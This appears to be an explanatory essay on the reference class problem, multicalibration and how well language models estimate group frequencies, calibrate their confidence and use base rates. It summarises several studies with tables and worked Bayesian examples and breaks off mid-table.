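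Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem also affects theories that don't treat probabilities as frequencies. These theories define probability as a share of equally possible cases, as the support that evidence gives to a claim, as a physical tendency or as a person's degree of belief, and versions of each have their own reference class problem. A physical tendency, for instance, belongs to a kind of set-up, and any single event is an instance of many kinds. Some versions escape the problem, but Hájek calls them "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why probability should guide our actions. For example, if any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable, we don't have to choose a class, but we also have no reason to rely on the resulting number.

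Forecasters often consult several classes instead of choosing one. *Multitudinous outside views*, a 2020 blog post by a superforecaster (one of the most accurate participants in a large forecasting tournament), considers how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un will live. Life expectancy for North Korean men was 68. Kim's father lived to 70 and his grandfather to 82, but his brother died at 46. The class that fits Kim best might be dictators of small nuclear powers who remember that Gaddafi was killed after giving up his nuclear programme, but Kim is its only member.

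Averaging the classes has faults. The average of 67% and 90% gives Alfred about a 79% chance of having paid, which is not the frequency in either class. Adding the class of attendees wearing hats, of whom 1% paid, lowers the average to 53%, although wearing a hat is not useful evidence of whether someone paid. Commenters on the post objected that a plain average gives too much weight to classes that barely apply or that largely repeat each other. The post's author agreed that averaging is better than relying on one class but worse than working out what each class shows.

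Choosing a reference class takes some theory of the subject. Tesla's share price, for example, had been between $200 and $1,000 for about 90% of the previous year, but it then stood at $1,800, so past prices were a poor guide to future ones. If share prices move roughly at random from their current level, the useful class is past *changes* in price. One forecaster had done very well on such questions by deriving probabilities from option prices, which reflect how much traders expect a share to move.

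### Multicalibration

Roth and Tolbert leave Alfred's case unsolved and turn to people who make thousands of predictions, such as insurers and hospitals. With that many cases, we can require the predictions to be right on average in every class we care about, instead of picking one class. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced this idea in 2018 as *multicalibration*. A model is multicalibrated for a list of classes if its average prediction in each class matches the actual frequency, within some small tolerance. The classes may overlap, and some may depend on the model's own predictions, such as "everyone given a 20% chance". Unlike Salmon's requirement, multicalibration covers only a stated list of classes, each large enough to measure.

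A simple procedure achieves it:

1. For each group on the list, compare the average prediction with the frequency of the outcome.
2. If a group is off by more than the tolerance, add its mean error (the frequency minus the average prediction) to every prediction in the group.
3. Check all the groups again, because a shift in one can upset another that overlaps with it. Stop when no group is off.

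Suppose a model gives everyone a probability of 0.7, and the population consists of two groups of equal size with actual rates of 0.9 and 0.5. The overall rate is 0.7, so the model is calibrated overall but miscalibrated in both groups.

| | Prediction for group A (rate 0.9) | Prediction for group B (rate 0.5) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| After shifting A by +0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.19 |
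| After shifting B by −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

After the shift to group A, the average prediction is 0.8 and the model is no longer calibrated overall, but its Brier score has already improved. This happens with every shift. Let *S* be a group with *n* members and a mean error of *d*, so that the differences *y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ average to *d*. Adding *d* to each prediction changes the group's mean squared error to

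$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}(y_i - p_i - d)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}(y_i - p_i)^2 - 2d \cdot d + d^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}(y_i - p_i)^2 - d^2$$

The group's score therefore falls by *d*², and the overall score falls by *d*² times the group's share of all cases. In the example, each shift lowers the overall score by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. If a shift pushes a prediction above 1 or below 0, cutting it back to 1 or 0 always brings it closer to the outcome.

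The Brier score can't fall below zero, so the procedure has to end. If the tolerance is 0.05 and the smallest group contains 10% of cases, every shift lowers the score by more than 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.00025. If the score starts at 0.21, there can be at most 840 shifts, which a computer can do in seconds.

### What multicalibration leaves open

Two models can both be multicalibrated and still disagree about the same person. Imagine a drug that helps old patients and harms young ones, tested on four groups of equal size:

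| Patients | Actual recovery rate | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, without the drug | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Young, with the drug | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Old, without the drug | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Old, with the drug | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

If the listed groups are "young", "old", "with the drug" and "without the drug", the recovery rate is 0.7 in each, and both models predict 0.7 on average. Both are therefore multicalibrated, even though their predictions differ by 20 points for every patient. Model 1 fails because the list leaves out the overlaps between groups, which is also why Alfred's case is hard.

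Roth and Tolbert mainly argue that such a disagreement can be used to correct the models. For the patients to whom Model 2 gives the higher probability, Model 1 predicts 0.7 and Model 2 predicts 0.9, so the actual frequency can't be close to both. It turns out to be 0.9, so Model 1's predictions for this group are wrong and should be raised by 0.2. The same reasoning applies to any two models that often differ substantially, and each correction lowers a Brier score, so the process ends with two models that nearly agree. For models with Brier scores of at most 0.1, they estimate that about 800 rounds and 34,000 cases would bring the predictions within 5 points of each other for 95% of people.

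The remaining 5% may include Alfred. Two models can also agree and both be wrong, because they can miss the same division. For example, a hospital with two copies of Model 1 would never discover that the drug harms young patients. Buchholz argued in 2023 that deep neural networks may escape the reference class problem in certain cases, because they can learn from many features without overfitting. Roth and Tolbert reply that training a model still amounts to grouping similar cases, and that equally accurate networks often disagree about individuals.

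Höltgen objects that fitting predictions to groups within the data isn't much better than predicting each group's average, and that someone chooses the groups in advance. The first objection is strongest when the original model is uninformative. The correction shifts every prediction in a group by the same amount, so it preserves the original model's information about differences within the group. But someone does have to supply either the list of groups or a second model for comparison, along with enough recorded outcomes from the population in question.

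### Which class does a model's answer belong to?

A chatbot's answer belongs to many reference classes. The same answer might be about medicine, about a rare disease, and in Polish, and the model's accuracy may differ in each class. The user wants to know how often the model is right on questions like this one, but most published figures cover whole tests, where overconfidence about drug doses can cancel out underconfidence about trivia.

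Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, found such cancelling in practice. When they pooled five exam subjects, a model's expected calibration error was only 0.02, but it was higher in each subject separately, and 250% higher in virology. They also tested LLaMA-65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, and the pooled error was lower than the error in most subjects. Part of this difference is noise, because chance raises the measured error when there are few questions. But Li and colleagues saw the same pattern on another test with more questions in each category.

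Their remedy is to infer the class from the user's questions. They trained a small second model to read 20 questions, without the answers, and predict how often the main model is right when its confidence is above each level. One task was to find a confidence threshold above which Google's PaLM 2-Large would be right at least 90% of the time. The method succeeded for 85% of the mixtures of subjects in the test, compared with 64% for a threshold based on all subjects together. It doesn't require known answers for the user's own topic, but training the second model required questions with known answers from many subjects.

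Another remedy is to correct a model's stated confidence separately in each group. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, did this after grouping questions and answers with similar meanings. Questions in smaller groups are more alike, but each group has fewer answers to learn from. Manggala and colleagues therefore developed a version that first fits a correction to the pooled data, which helps when a group has few answers.

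The benefit of using groups can be small. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) grouped questions by clustering similar ones, or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions such as whether a question was about maths. They then corrected the confidence scores of four models, all much weaker than current ones. The table shows average results on MMLU. The topic columns give squared calibration errors, so 0.006 corresponds to a typical gap of about 8 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

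| Correction | Brier score | Error in medicine | Error in ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.305 | 0.062 | 0.178 |
| Binning, without groups | 0.230 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Smooth curve, without groups | 0.228 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Original multicalibration | 0.252 | 0.020 | 0.075 |
| Improved multicalibration | 0.225 | 0.006 | 0.019 |

The original algorithm had a worse Brier score than either correction without groups. It estimated many shifts from only a few answers, so it partly fitted chance patterns. The improved version uses larger sets of answers for its corrections and stops when the score on separate data no longer improves. It did best in all three columns, but a single smooth curve fitted to all the answers did almost as well, so most of the gain came from correcting the scores at all rather than from using groups.

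A newer experiment found larger benefits, though not mainly from topics. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, studied Qwen3-8B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning. After correcting its confidence scores by topic, they looked at answers about computer security with a corrected confidence between 70 and 80%. These answers averaged 76.1% confidence and 74.7% accuracy, so the class seemed well calibrated. But when the written reasoning included several plausible answers, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the other 53 answers. Judging from these figures, the less accurate group had only about 34 answers, and the example was picked to illustrate the problem.

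The full results support the same point. Fedorova and colleagues had a language model label each piece of reasoning, for instance by whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or checked a step, and used these labels as groups. The table shows Brier scores on two exam-style tests and two sets of trivia questions.

| Groups used for the correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
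|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One group for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Features of the reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Features of the reasoning were more useful than topics on three of the four tests. Compared with a single correction for all answers, a correction based only on these features also improved calibration *within* topics, even though it didn't use topic labels. For this model, "answers where it hesitated between options" seems to be a better reference class than "answers about computer security". The method relies on these features correlating with errors, so it can work even if the written reasoning isn't a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. It also needs answers already marked right or wrong, from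 the kind of questions people will use it on, because a correction fitted to trivia may fail on politics.

Language is another reference class that pooled figures can hide. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compared eight model families in more than 100 languages and found systematic differences in calibration between English and the other languages. A calibration figure measured in English may therefore mislead someone who asks in another language.

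### Showing people the record on similar cases

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving information about similar cases to doctors who use AI. It cites a controlled study of 272 participants in which showing an AI's performance on similar past cases improved decisions, while stating its overall accuracy did not. It adds that the information on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong.

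The original study is weaker support for this advice than the summary suggests. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested American adults recruited online, not doctors. Participants used census data to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was a random forest, not a language model. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which places a person in a group of similar people and estimates their chance of a high income from the share of that group who have one. The program averages these estimates, so in effect it averages many reference classes, chosen for how well they predict income.

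To describe the AI's record on similar cases, Behzad and colleagues trained another decision tree to predict the AI's mistakes. This tree sorted people into groups, and participants saw how often the AI had been right in the relevant group. The researchers picked the 40 cases so that the AI was right in 80% of them.

| What participants saw | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
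| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. So accuracy on similar cases helped where overall accuracy did not, but the AI's ordinary confidence score helped at least as much. The gains were small, about one or two more correct judgments out of 40.

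The claim about high-confidence mistakes needs more correction. For four of the AI's eight mistakes, both the confidence score and the accuracy for similar people were below 80%, which gave participants a warning. For the other four, both were misleadingly high. When the accuracy for similar people was low, participants who saw it had about 45% lower odds of following the AI than those who saw only the prediction. But when it was misleadingly high, their odds of following the AI's mistake were nearly 90% higher. Misleadingly high confidence scores raised the odds even more, to almost three times those of people who saw only the prediction, although the difference between the two formats was not statistically significant.

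Showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases may therefore do less harm than showing a confidence score when the AI is confidently wrong, but in this experiment it was worse than showing no reliability information. How much it would help doctors depends on how often the chosen class is misleading, and the experiment fixed this in advance at half of the AI's mistakes.

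## Do language models know how common things are in a given group?

Choosing a reference class helps only if someone knows how often the outcome occurs in it. Hospitals and insurers can look this up in their records, but most people who ask a chatbot can't, so the model has to supply the figure from what it learned in training. Researchers test this ability by asking a model for a frequency or an average in a named group and checking the answer against a large survey or database.

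### Averages for unusual groups

A model may have memorised a famous statistic, such as the share of Americans with diabetes. *OpenEstimate*, a test by Renda, Ross and Andreas (ICLR 2026), therefore uses groups that few people are likely to have written about. Its data come from the American health survey NHANES, Glassdoor job postings and PitchBook company records. A program picked up to three conditions at random and calculated an average for the people, jobs or companies that met them, such as the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The program kept a group only if it was large enough and its average differed clearly from the overall one. This produced 178 statistics, of which 74 concern health, 61 companies and 43 pay. Nineteen of them describe a whole dataset.

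The models had to answer with a probability distribution and specify its shape, centre and width. The width represents uncertainty about the group's average, not variation among individuals.

Errors in kilograms and errors in dollars are hard to compare, so Renda and colleagues compared each error with that of a simple baseline. They drew five random records from the group and combined them with a nearly uniform prior, which gives an estimate close to the mean of the five. This baseline is modest because five records give only a rough estimate. If weights in a group have a standard deviation of 20 kg, the mean of five people's weights differs from the group's true mean by about 7 kg on average, compared with about 3 kg for the mean of thirty.

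Most models had an average error at least as large as that of the estimate from the five records, and some did significantly worse. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than the rival estimate as the number of records grew. In "Model with records", the model's distribution replaced the uniform prior, and the rival estimate used the same records without the model.

| Data | Estimate | 5 records | 10 records | 20 records | 30 records |
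|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Model alone | 74.3% | 59.5% | 47.3% | 37.8% |
| Health | Model with records | 70.4% | 65.1% | 56.6% | 50.4% |
| Companies | Model alone | 50.8% | 50.8% | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| Companies | Model with records | 69.6% | 76.5% | 80.1% | 81.6% |
| Pay | Model alone | 37.0% | 21.7% | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| Pay | Model with records | 71.4% | 69.0% | 68.1% | 70.5% |

On health, the model's estimates were usually more accurate than estimates from five records but less accurate than estimates from thirty. On pay, they were usually less accurate than estimates from even five records. The company results hardly change with the number of records, probably because a few companies raise enormous sums, which makes even an average of thirty records unreliable.

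The model's estimate was still useful when combined with data, even on pay, where it was poor by itself. Suppose the true average salary for a job is $90,000. The model estimates $80,000 with a standard deviation of $10,000, and five job postings average $96,000 with a standard error of $10,000. Bayes' rule weights each estimate by one over its squared uncertainty. The weights are equal here, so the combined estimate is the average of the two, $88,000, which is closer to the true salary than either one alone.

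This works only if the model's stated uncertainty is reasonable. If the model had given a standard deviation of $2,000, its estimate would have received 25 times the weight of the postings. The combined estimate would have been about $80,600, so the postings would hardly have corrected the model's mistake.

### How sure the models were

Renda and colleagues scored the whole distributions with a relative of the Brier score, the continuous ranked probability score. For every possible value *x*, it takes the probability *F*(*x*) that the model gave to the true value lying at or below *x*, and compares it with the fact:

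$$\text{CRPS} = \int \bigl(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\bigr)^2 dx$$

Here *y* is the true value, and the bracket equals 1 when *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. A distribution gets a higher, and therefore worse, score if it is in the wrong place, too narrow around a wrong value, or needlessly wide. o4-mini's score was 1.01 times that of the five-record baseline on companies, 1.17 times on health and 2.42 times on pay. GPT-4o's ratios were 1.10, 1.86 and 3.31.

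If the distributions were well calibrated, a quarter of the true values would fall in the lowest quarter of each distribution. For every model, more than a quarter did, so the models tended to guess too high. Whether the distributions were wide enough depended on the subject. With a normal distribution, 80% of true values should lie within about 1.3 standard deviations of the estimate, but on company data it took three standard deviations to include that many, even for the best models. On pay, the distributions were wide enough but centred in the wrong place. Wider distributions went with larger errors on health questions, but not reliably on company data or pay. Changing the prompt, the randomness of the output or the amount of reasoning made little difference.

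Renda and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test that included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025. They asked eleven models 400 questions about personality traits, health and jobs, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. The models answered each question with an estimate and a range that should contain the true figure with 95% probability.

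The ranges contained the true figure only 9 to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true figure 42.6% of the time, and its typical error was about 23% of the true value. The much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 managed 9.5%, with a typical error of about 90%. As in OpenEstimate, more reasoning did not consistently improve the results.

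Hobor and colleagues could repair the ranges by widening them based on the model's past errors, which requires at least 15 questions with known answers for each model and subject. Their formula makes the new range extend two to five times the original range's full width on each side of the estimate. The new range is therefore four to ten times as wide as the original, although they describe the expansion as two- to fivefold.

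On questions from the American health survey, the models' answers were also consistently too low. Their median answer was 18.0%, while the median true figure was 40.3%. Hobor and colleagues also report that the models beat a constant guess of 50% in 97.5% of cases when the true figure was below 20%, but in only 57.8% when it was above 50%. This comparison is weaker evidence of bias, since almost any low guess beats 50% when a condition is rare. But the medians suggest that models treat common health conditions as rarer than they are, possibly because people seldom write about conditions as ordinary as having smoked a hundred cigarettes.

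### Differences between groups

A model could know that about 10% of adults have some illness without knowing how the figure varies with age or income. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) tested whether models know about such variation, using 169 tasks based on ten US data sources, from the census to arrest statistics. A score of 0 meant a model did no better than an uninformed guess, and 100 meant its answers were statistically indistinguishable from the real distribution.

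They either asked whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana and read the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no", or asked for the percentage directly. On groups defined by one condition, the best open models scored 22 with the first method and 41 with the second. On groups defined by two to five conditions, the models scored 17 and 33. So a model may be able to estimate a frequency more accurately than its answers about a typical member of the group suggest, and it is better to ask for the frequency itself.

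GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models on a selection of the harder tasks, but still scored below a baseline that got 46 by using the correct overall average as its answer for every group. These are old models, and no one has published results for newer ones on the same tasks.

The baseline has an advantage because it starts with the true overall average. Suppose an illness affects 10% of young people and 20% of old people, and the two groups are of equal size. The baseline estimates 15% for both and is off by 5 points each time. A model that estimates 20% and 30% gets the difference between the groups exactly right but is off by 10 points each time, so it scores worse. Scoring worse than the baseline therefore doesn't prove that a model has no information about how groups differ.

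*Population Fidelity* (2026) found that models' estimates of survey answers captured some of the real pattern in the answers but got the levels wrong. For demographic subgroups, the models were more accurate than a guess at the centre of the survey's answers in only 157 of 4,440 cases. But on a separate measure of whether the estimates had the right structure, where that guess scores zero, the models scored above zero in 134 of 164 combinations.

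Models can also get the differences between groups wrong. *Necessary for What?* (2026) studied models that answer surveys in place of real people and found that they made demographic groups look more alike than they are. The models preserved differences in people's circumstances but reduced or even reversed differences in attitudes, most of all between religious and ethnic groups. If a user asks about attitudes in a narrower class, the model may therefore give nearly the same answer as for the broad one, or adjust it in the wrong direction.

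### Spread within a group

An average doesn't show how much individuals differ from it, which people often need to know too. LifeEval, the sixth question set in the study by Michael and colleagues, tests whether models know how much lifespans vary. Each prompt gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that this guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

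For this task the true probability is known. Let the guess be *k*, the margin *r*, the age already reached *a* and the sex *s*. Then

$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s)$$

where *S*ᵢ is the probability that someone alive at age *a* is still alive at age *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the probability of dying within a year of reaching *i*. Each term is the share of people who die at age *i*. Adding the terms gives everyone alive at the start of the range minus everyone still alive at the end, divided by the number alive at age *a*.

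One of the paper's sample prompts concerns an American man who has lived to at least 25, with a margin of five years. The sample answer is 78, with a confidence of 35%. In the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* for 2022, 97,963 of every 100,000 males reach 25, 64,379 reach 73 and 35,557 reach 84. The true probability of dying aged 73 to 83 is therefore

$$\frac{64{,}379 - 35{,}557}{97{,}963} = 29.4\%$$

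and the answer is overconfident by almost 6 points. With the same guess, the probability would be 8.1% for a margin of one year, 54.7% for ten years and 85.8% for twenty.

A guess of 85 would have been better than 78. It had a 34.7% chance of being within five years, almost exactly the stated 35%. A man alive at 25 lives to 76 on average, which is close to 78, but early deaths pull that average down, and more men die in their mid-eighties than at any other age. Knowing the average isn't enough to answer well, because the best guess and its probability both depend on the shape of the distribution.

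Across all eleven models, the stated probability at the one-year margin averaged 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. At the twenty-year margin the models were underconfident, averaging 80.5% when the true figure was 92.0%. This is the hard-easy effect again, but here the prompt contains everything that determines how hard the question is. A model that knew how lifespans vary could work out that a one-year margin leaves little chance of success.

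Reasoning models came much closer to doing this than ordinary chat models:

| | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability that the guess was within the margin | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated probability | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between stated and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The best possible guesses would have reached 56.8%, so both groups guessed the age at death nearly as well as anyone could. They differed in how well they judged their chance of being right. In the most extreme case, Claude Haiku 3 guessed almost as well as the others, but its confidence averaged 80% and hardly changed with the difficulty of the question.

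The chat models include older and smaller ones, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Reasoning may matter more here than in the tests by Renda and by Hobor because lifespans are well documented. A model that knows roughly how many people die at each age can calculate the chance for a given margin, but reasoning can't supply a missing fact about blood mercury. Michael and colleagues also compared different models, while the other two studies mostly changed the reasoning setting of the same model. All the LifeEval models date from 2024 or 2025.

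### Groups inside other groups

When one group contains another, a model's answers about the two can contradict each other, and we can detect this without knowing the true answers. Biologists group species into genera, genera into families and families into orders, so a genus can't contain more species than its family. For *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, a small, informal test, DanRKAlex (2026) asked six models how many species various groups of birds contain. Each question came in a separate session, so the models couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. They gave a low, middle and high estimate, with a 10% chance that the true number was below the low one and a 10% chance that it was above the high one.

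Only two answers broke the rule outright, both from Claude Haiku 4.5. A more common mistake among the weaker models (Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) was giving a genus and its family the same size. The sizes can match when a family has only one genus, but DanRKAlex read the models' reasoning and concluded that they had confused genus with family. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 didn't make this mistake.

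Consistent answers can still be wrong. *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know*, DanRKAlex's other account of the test, counts how often each model was both consistent and right. Sonnet 5 was both in 22 of 28 cases, and Opus 4.8 in 19 of 28. That difference could easily be due to chance. Each model answered only 54 questions, and DanRKAlex estimates that telling the two apart would take more than 3,000. Opus seemed to do better on groups that biologists are still revising, such as the hawk genus *Accipiter*. DanRKAlex also doubts whether the models fully understood what the low and high estimates meant.

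The same kind of check works for frequencies, but the rule is different. A narrower class always has fewer members, while an outcome can be more or less common in it. However, the frequency in the whole group must lie within the range of the frequencies in its parts. If a model gives the rate of an illness as 10% for adults, 12% for men and 11% for women, at least one figure is wrong. Anyone can run this test on a chatbot, but passing it proves little, because a model that gives the same wrong figure for every group will pass.

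### Recall or interpolation?

A model could give a correct figure by recalling a published table it memorised, or by interpolating, which means starting from groups it knows about and adjusting for the differences. Interpolation is more useful because often no table covers the group that fits a user's case.

Some models evidently recalled the life tables behind LifeEval. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to search the models' explanations for specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of recall in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and half of o3's, but in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 answers. Yet Sonnet 3.7's calibration error was 0.040, not much above Gemini's 0.025. This suggests that general knowledge of how long people live was enough to do well, although the check can miss a model that uses a table without mentioning it. Overconfidence at narrow margins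 also remained after they removed every answer that showed signs of recall.

The evidence from Plečko and colleagues on whether models memorised the figures is mixed. Models did best on arrests, the census, university degrees and occupations, and the exact figures for three of these four sources are on public websites. But the researchers found no link between performance and how familiar a question was to a model, which they estimated from how predictable the question's text was. Predictability is only an indirect sign of memorisation.

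Searching the web made models' estimates worse overall in a small trial by Hobor and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5's typical error more than doubled, though GPT-5.2 may have improved slightly. The questions asked for statistics that don't appear in published sources in that form, so a search may have turned up figures for a similar but different class. Web search also didn't help GPT-4.1 on eleven of Plečko's tasks where it had scored zero. These results suggest that the lack of a published figure may not be the main problem.

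*Scalable Delphi* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. It asked models to estimate what share of a set of hacking challenges various AI agents had solved. From memory, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by an average of 18.9 and 13.4 percentage points. When they also saw descriptions and results of other agents, the errors fell to 4.5 and 4.9 points. The errors were only slightly larger, at 5.3 and 6.7 points, for agents whose results came out after the models' training data ended. So these models were good at interpolating between comparable cases they were given. In most of the other tests, models also had to recall the comparable cases.

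Published statistics may contain much of what a model needs to know how common things are in a given group. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a fairly small model trained only on such statistics. It predicted the direction of group differences in opinion surveys as accurately as Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 did. However, the author founded the company that sells the model, and neither the model nor its training data is public.

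Language models seem to estimate the direction of an effect more easily than its size. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked models how strongly various features affect an outcome, such as how floor area affects a home's price. When they replaced the features' names with labels such as "feature 1", Claude Opus 4.7 estimated zero for every effect, so its usual estimates depended on the names. To rule out memorised data, they then used 1,434 New York home sales from May and June 2026, after the models' training. When there were only 20 sales to learn from, adding estimates from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reduced the prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best standard method. The model could still have been recalling long-established facts about house prices.

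Zou and Liu therefore also wrote three new problems, such as how the pressure of a fluid drops along a pipe, without giving the formula. Gemini got the direction of every real effect right and gave irrelevant features an effect of zero. But its estimates of the effects' sizes were inaccurate, and the benefit disappeared once there were 50 data points.

Much of the error in the other problems arose because the models reported the effect of each feature by itself, when the question was about its effect with the other features held fixed. Suppose large homes cost 20% more than average and homes with many bedrooms cost 15% more. Most homes with many bedrooms *are* large, so adding the two figures would count much of the same difference twice. A home with both features might cost only 22% more than average. Estimating an average for a group defined by several conditions involves the same difficulty.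 Zou and Liu studied individual effects rather than group averages, so it is still unknown how much this mistake contributed to the errors in OpenEstimate.

Asking again doesn't help much with such errors. Averaging 20 answers from Gemini was no more accurate than using one. The errors of Gemini and Claude also had correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, so a second chatbot giving the same figure for a group may add very little evidence that the figure is right.

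## Do models use base rates well when they judge a case?

A model may know how common something is and still ignore it when judging a case. Kahneman's curriculum expert knew how long similar projects had taken, but his estimate for his own project was still far too low. Most cases also come with their own evidence, such as a test result or a news report, and judging them well requires giving the right weight to both that evidence and the base rate.

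### Bayes' rule and base-rate neglect

Suppose 2% of the people in some group have a disease. A test detects 90% of those who have it, but also wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. Among 1,000 people, 20 have the disease and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 healthy people. So 116 people test positive, and only 18 of them, or 15.5%, have the disease. Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation in probabilities, with *D* for having the disease and + for a positive test:

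$$P(D \mid +) = \frac{P(+ \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(+ \mid D)\,P(D) + P(+ \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 0.155$$

The rule is simpler in odds. The prior odds of disease are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A positive result is nine times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one, so the *likelihood ratio* is 9. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 9 to 49, which is again a probability of 15.5%. Because the odds form keeps the base rate and the evidence separate, we can use it to see which of the two was misjudged in a wrong answer.

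Base-rate neglect means judging by the evidence alone. In this example, it might lead someone to answer 90% because the test detects 90% of cases. *CogBias* (2026) traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Kahneman and Tversky, who found that people judge by how well a case resembles a type. It also cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found signs of the same error in many surgeons' answers about test results.

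An answer can also be wrong because the starting estimate was wrong. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023) compared a language model with 553 clinicians on five cases. In the pneumonia case, the correct probability before any test was 25 to 42%, but the model's median estimate was 72% and the clinicians' was 80%. After a positive test, both estimates were 95%, when the correct range was 46 to 65%. Much of that error was already present in the pre-test estimates. To study updating by itself, researchers therefore supply the numbers or compare a model's answers with one another.

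### Updating on known numbers

Three current models made no errors on simple problems of this kind when they reasoned before answering. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models a list of past cases with known outcomes and then a new case. Each case had zero, one, three or five yes-or-no features. The models estimated the probability of the outcome and, in separate prompts, chose actions under nine different penalties for being wrong. GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort, made no mistakes when the cases had zero or one feature.

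With more features, the models made errors, mainly in the probabilities. They may have chosen the wrong reference class. In this test the outcome depends only on *how many* features a case has, and the list contains 50 past cases for each number. The prompt doesn't explain this. If the new case has two of the five features, there are ten possible pairs, so only about five of the 50 past cases with two features have the same pair. When Sun and colleagues scored the models against the frequencies for exact combinations instead, the errors shrank. The models had apparently preferred the narrower class, even though it contained too few cases to give a reliable frequency.

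Reasoning greatly improved the choice of action. Even when Sun and colleagues supplied the correct probability, GPT-5.5 chose the best action only 87 to 90% of the time without reasoning, but did so reliably with medium reasoning effort.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested older, small open models without any written reasoning. They measured the probabilities the models gave to "heads" and "tails" after a phrase such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads. The researchers then added a sentence stating the coin's rate of heads, from 0 to 100%. Models that had only learned to predict text mostly ignored it and still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80%. This is a very pure case of base-rate neglect, because the prompt gave no other information about the coin. Models with further training as assistants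 did somewhat better, especially when the rate was 0 or 100%.

Showing the models a series of flips worked better than stating the rate. Three flips already helped noticeably, although even 100 did not bring the models all the way to the right probability. To see how the models updated, Gupta and colleagues used sequences of 100 flips in which the coin landed on heads 75% of the time in the first half and 25% in the second. They fitted a version of Bayes' rule that gradually forgets. It keeps a running count for heads, *α*, and another for tails, *β*, and estimates the chance of heads as *α*/(*α* + *β*). At each flip it first shrinks both counts:

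$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + [\text{heads}], \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + [\text{tails}]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the coin landed that way and 0 otherwise. Ordinary Bayesian updating has *γ* = 1, so every flip counts equally. With a smaller *γ*, the latest flip has a weight of 1, the one before it *γ*, the one before that *γ*², and so on. These weights add up to at most 1/(1 − *γ*), however many flips there are.

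| Model | *γ*, text prediction only | Total weight, in flips | *γ*, trained as assistant | Total weight, in flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
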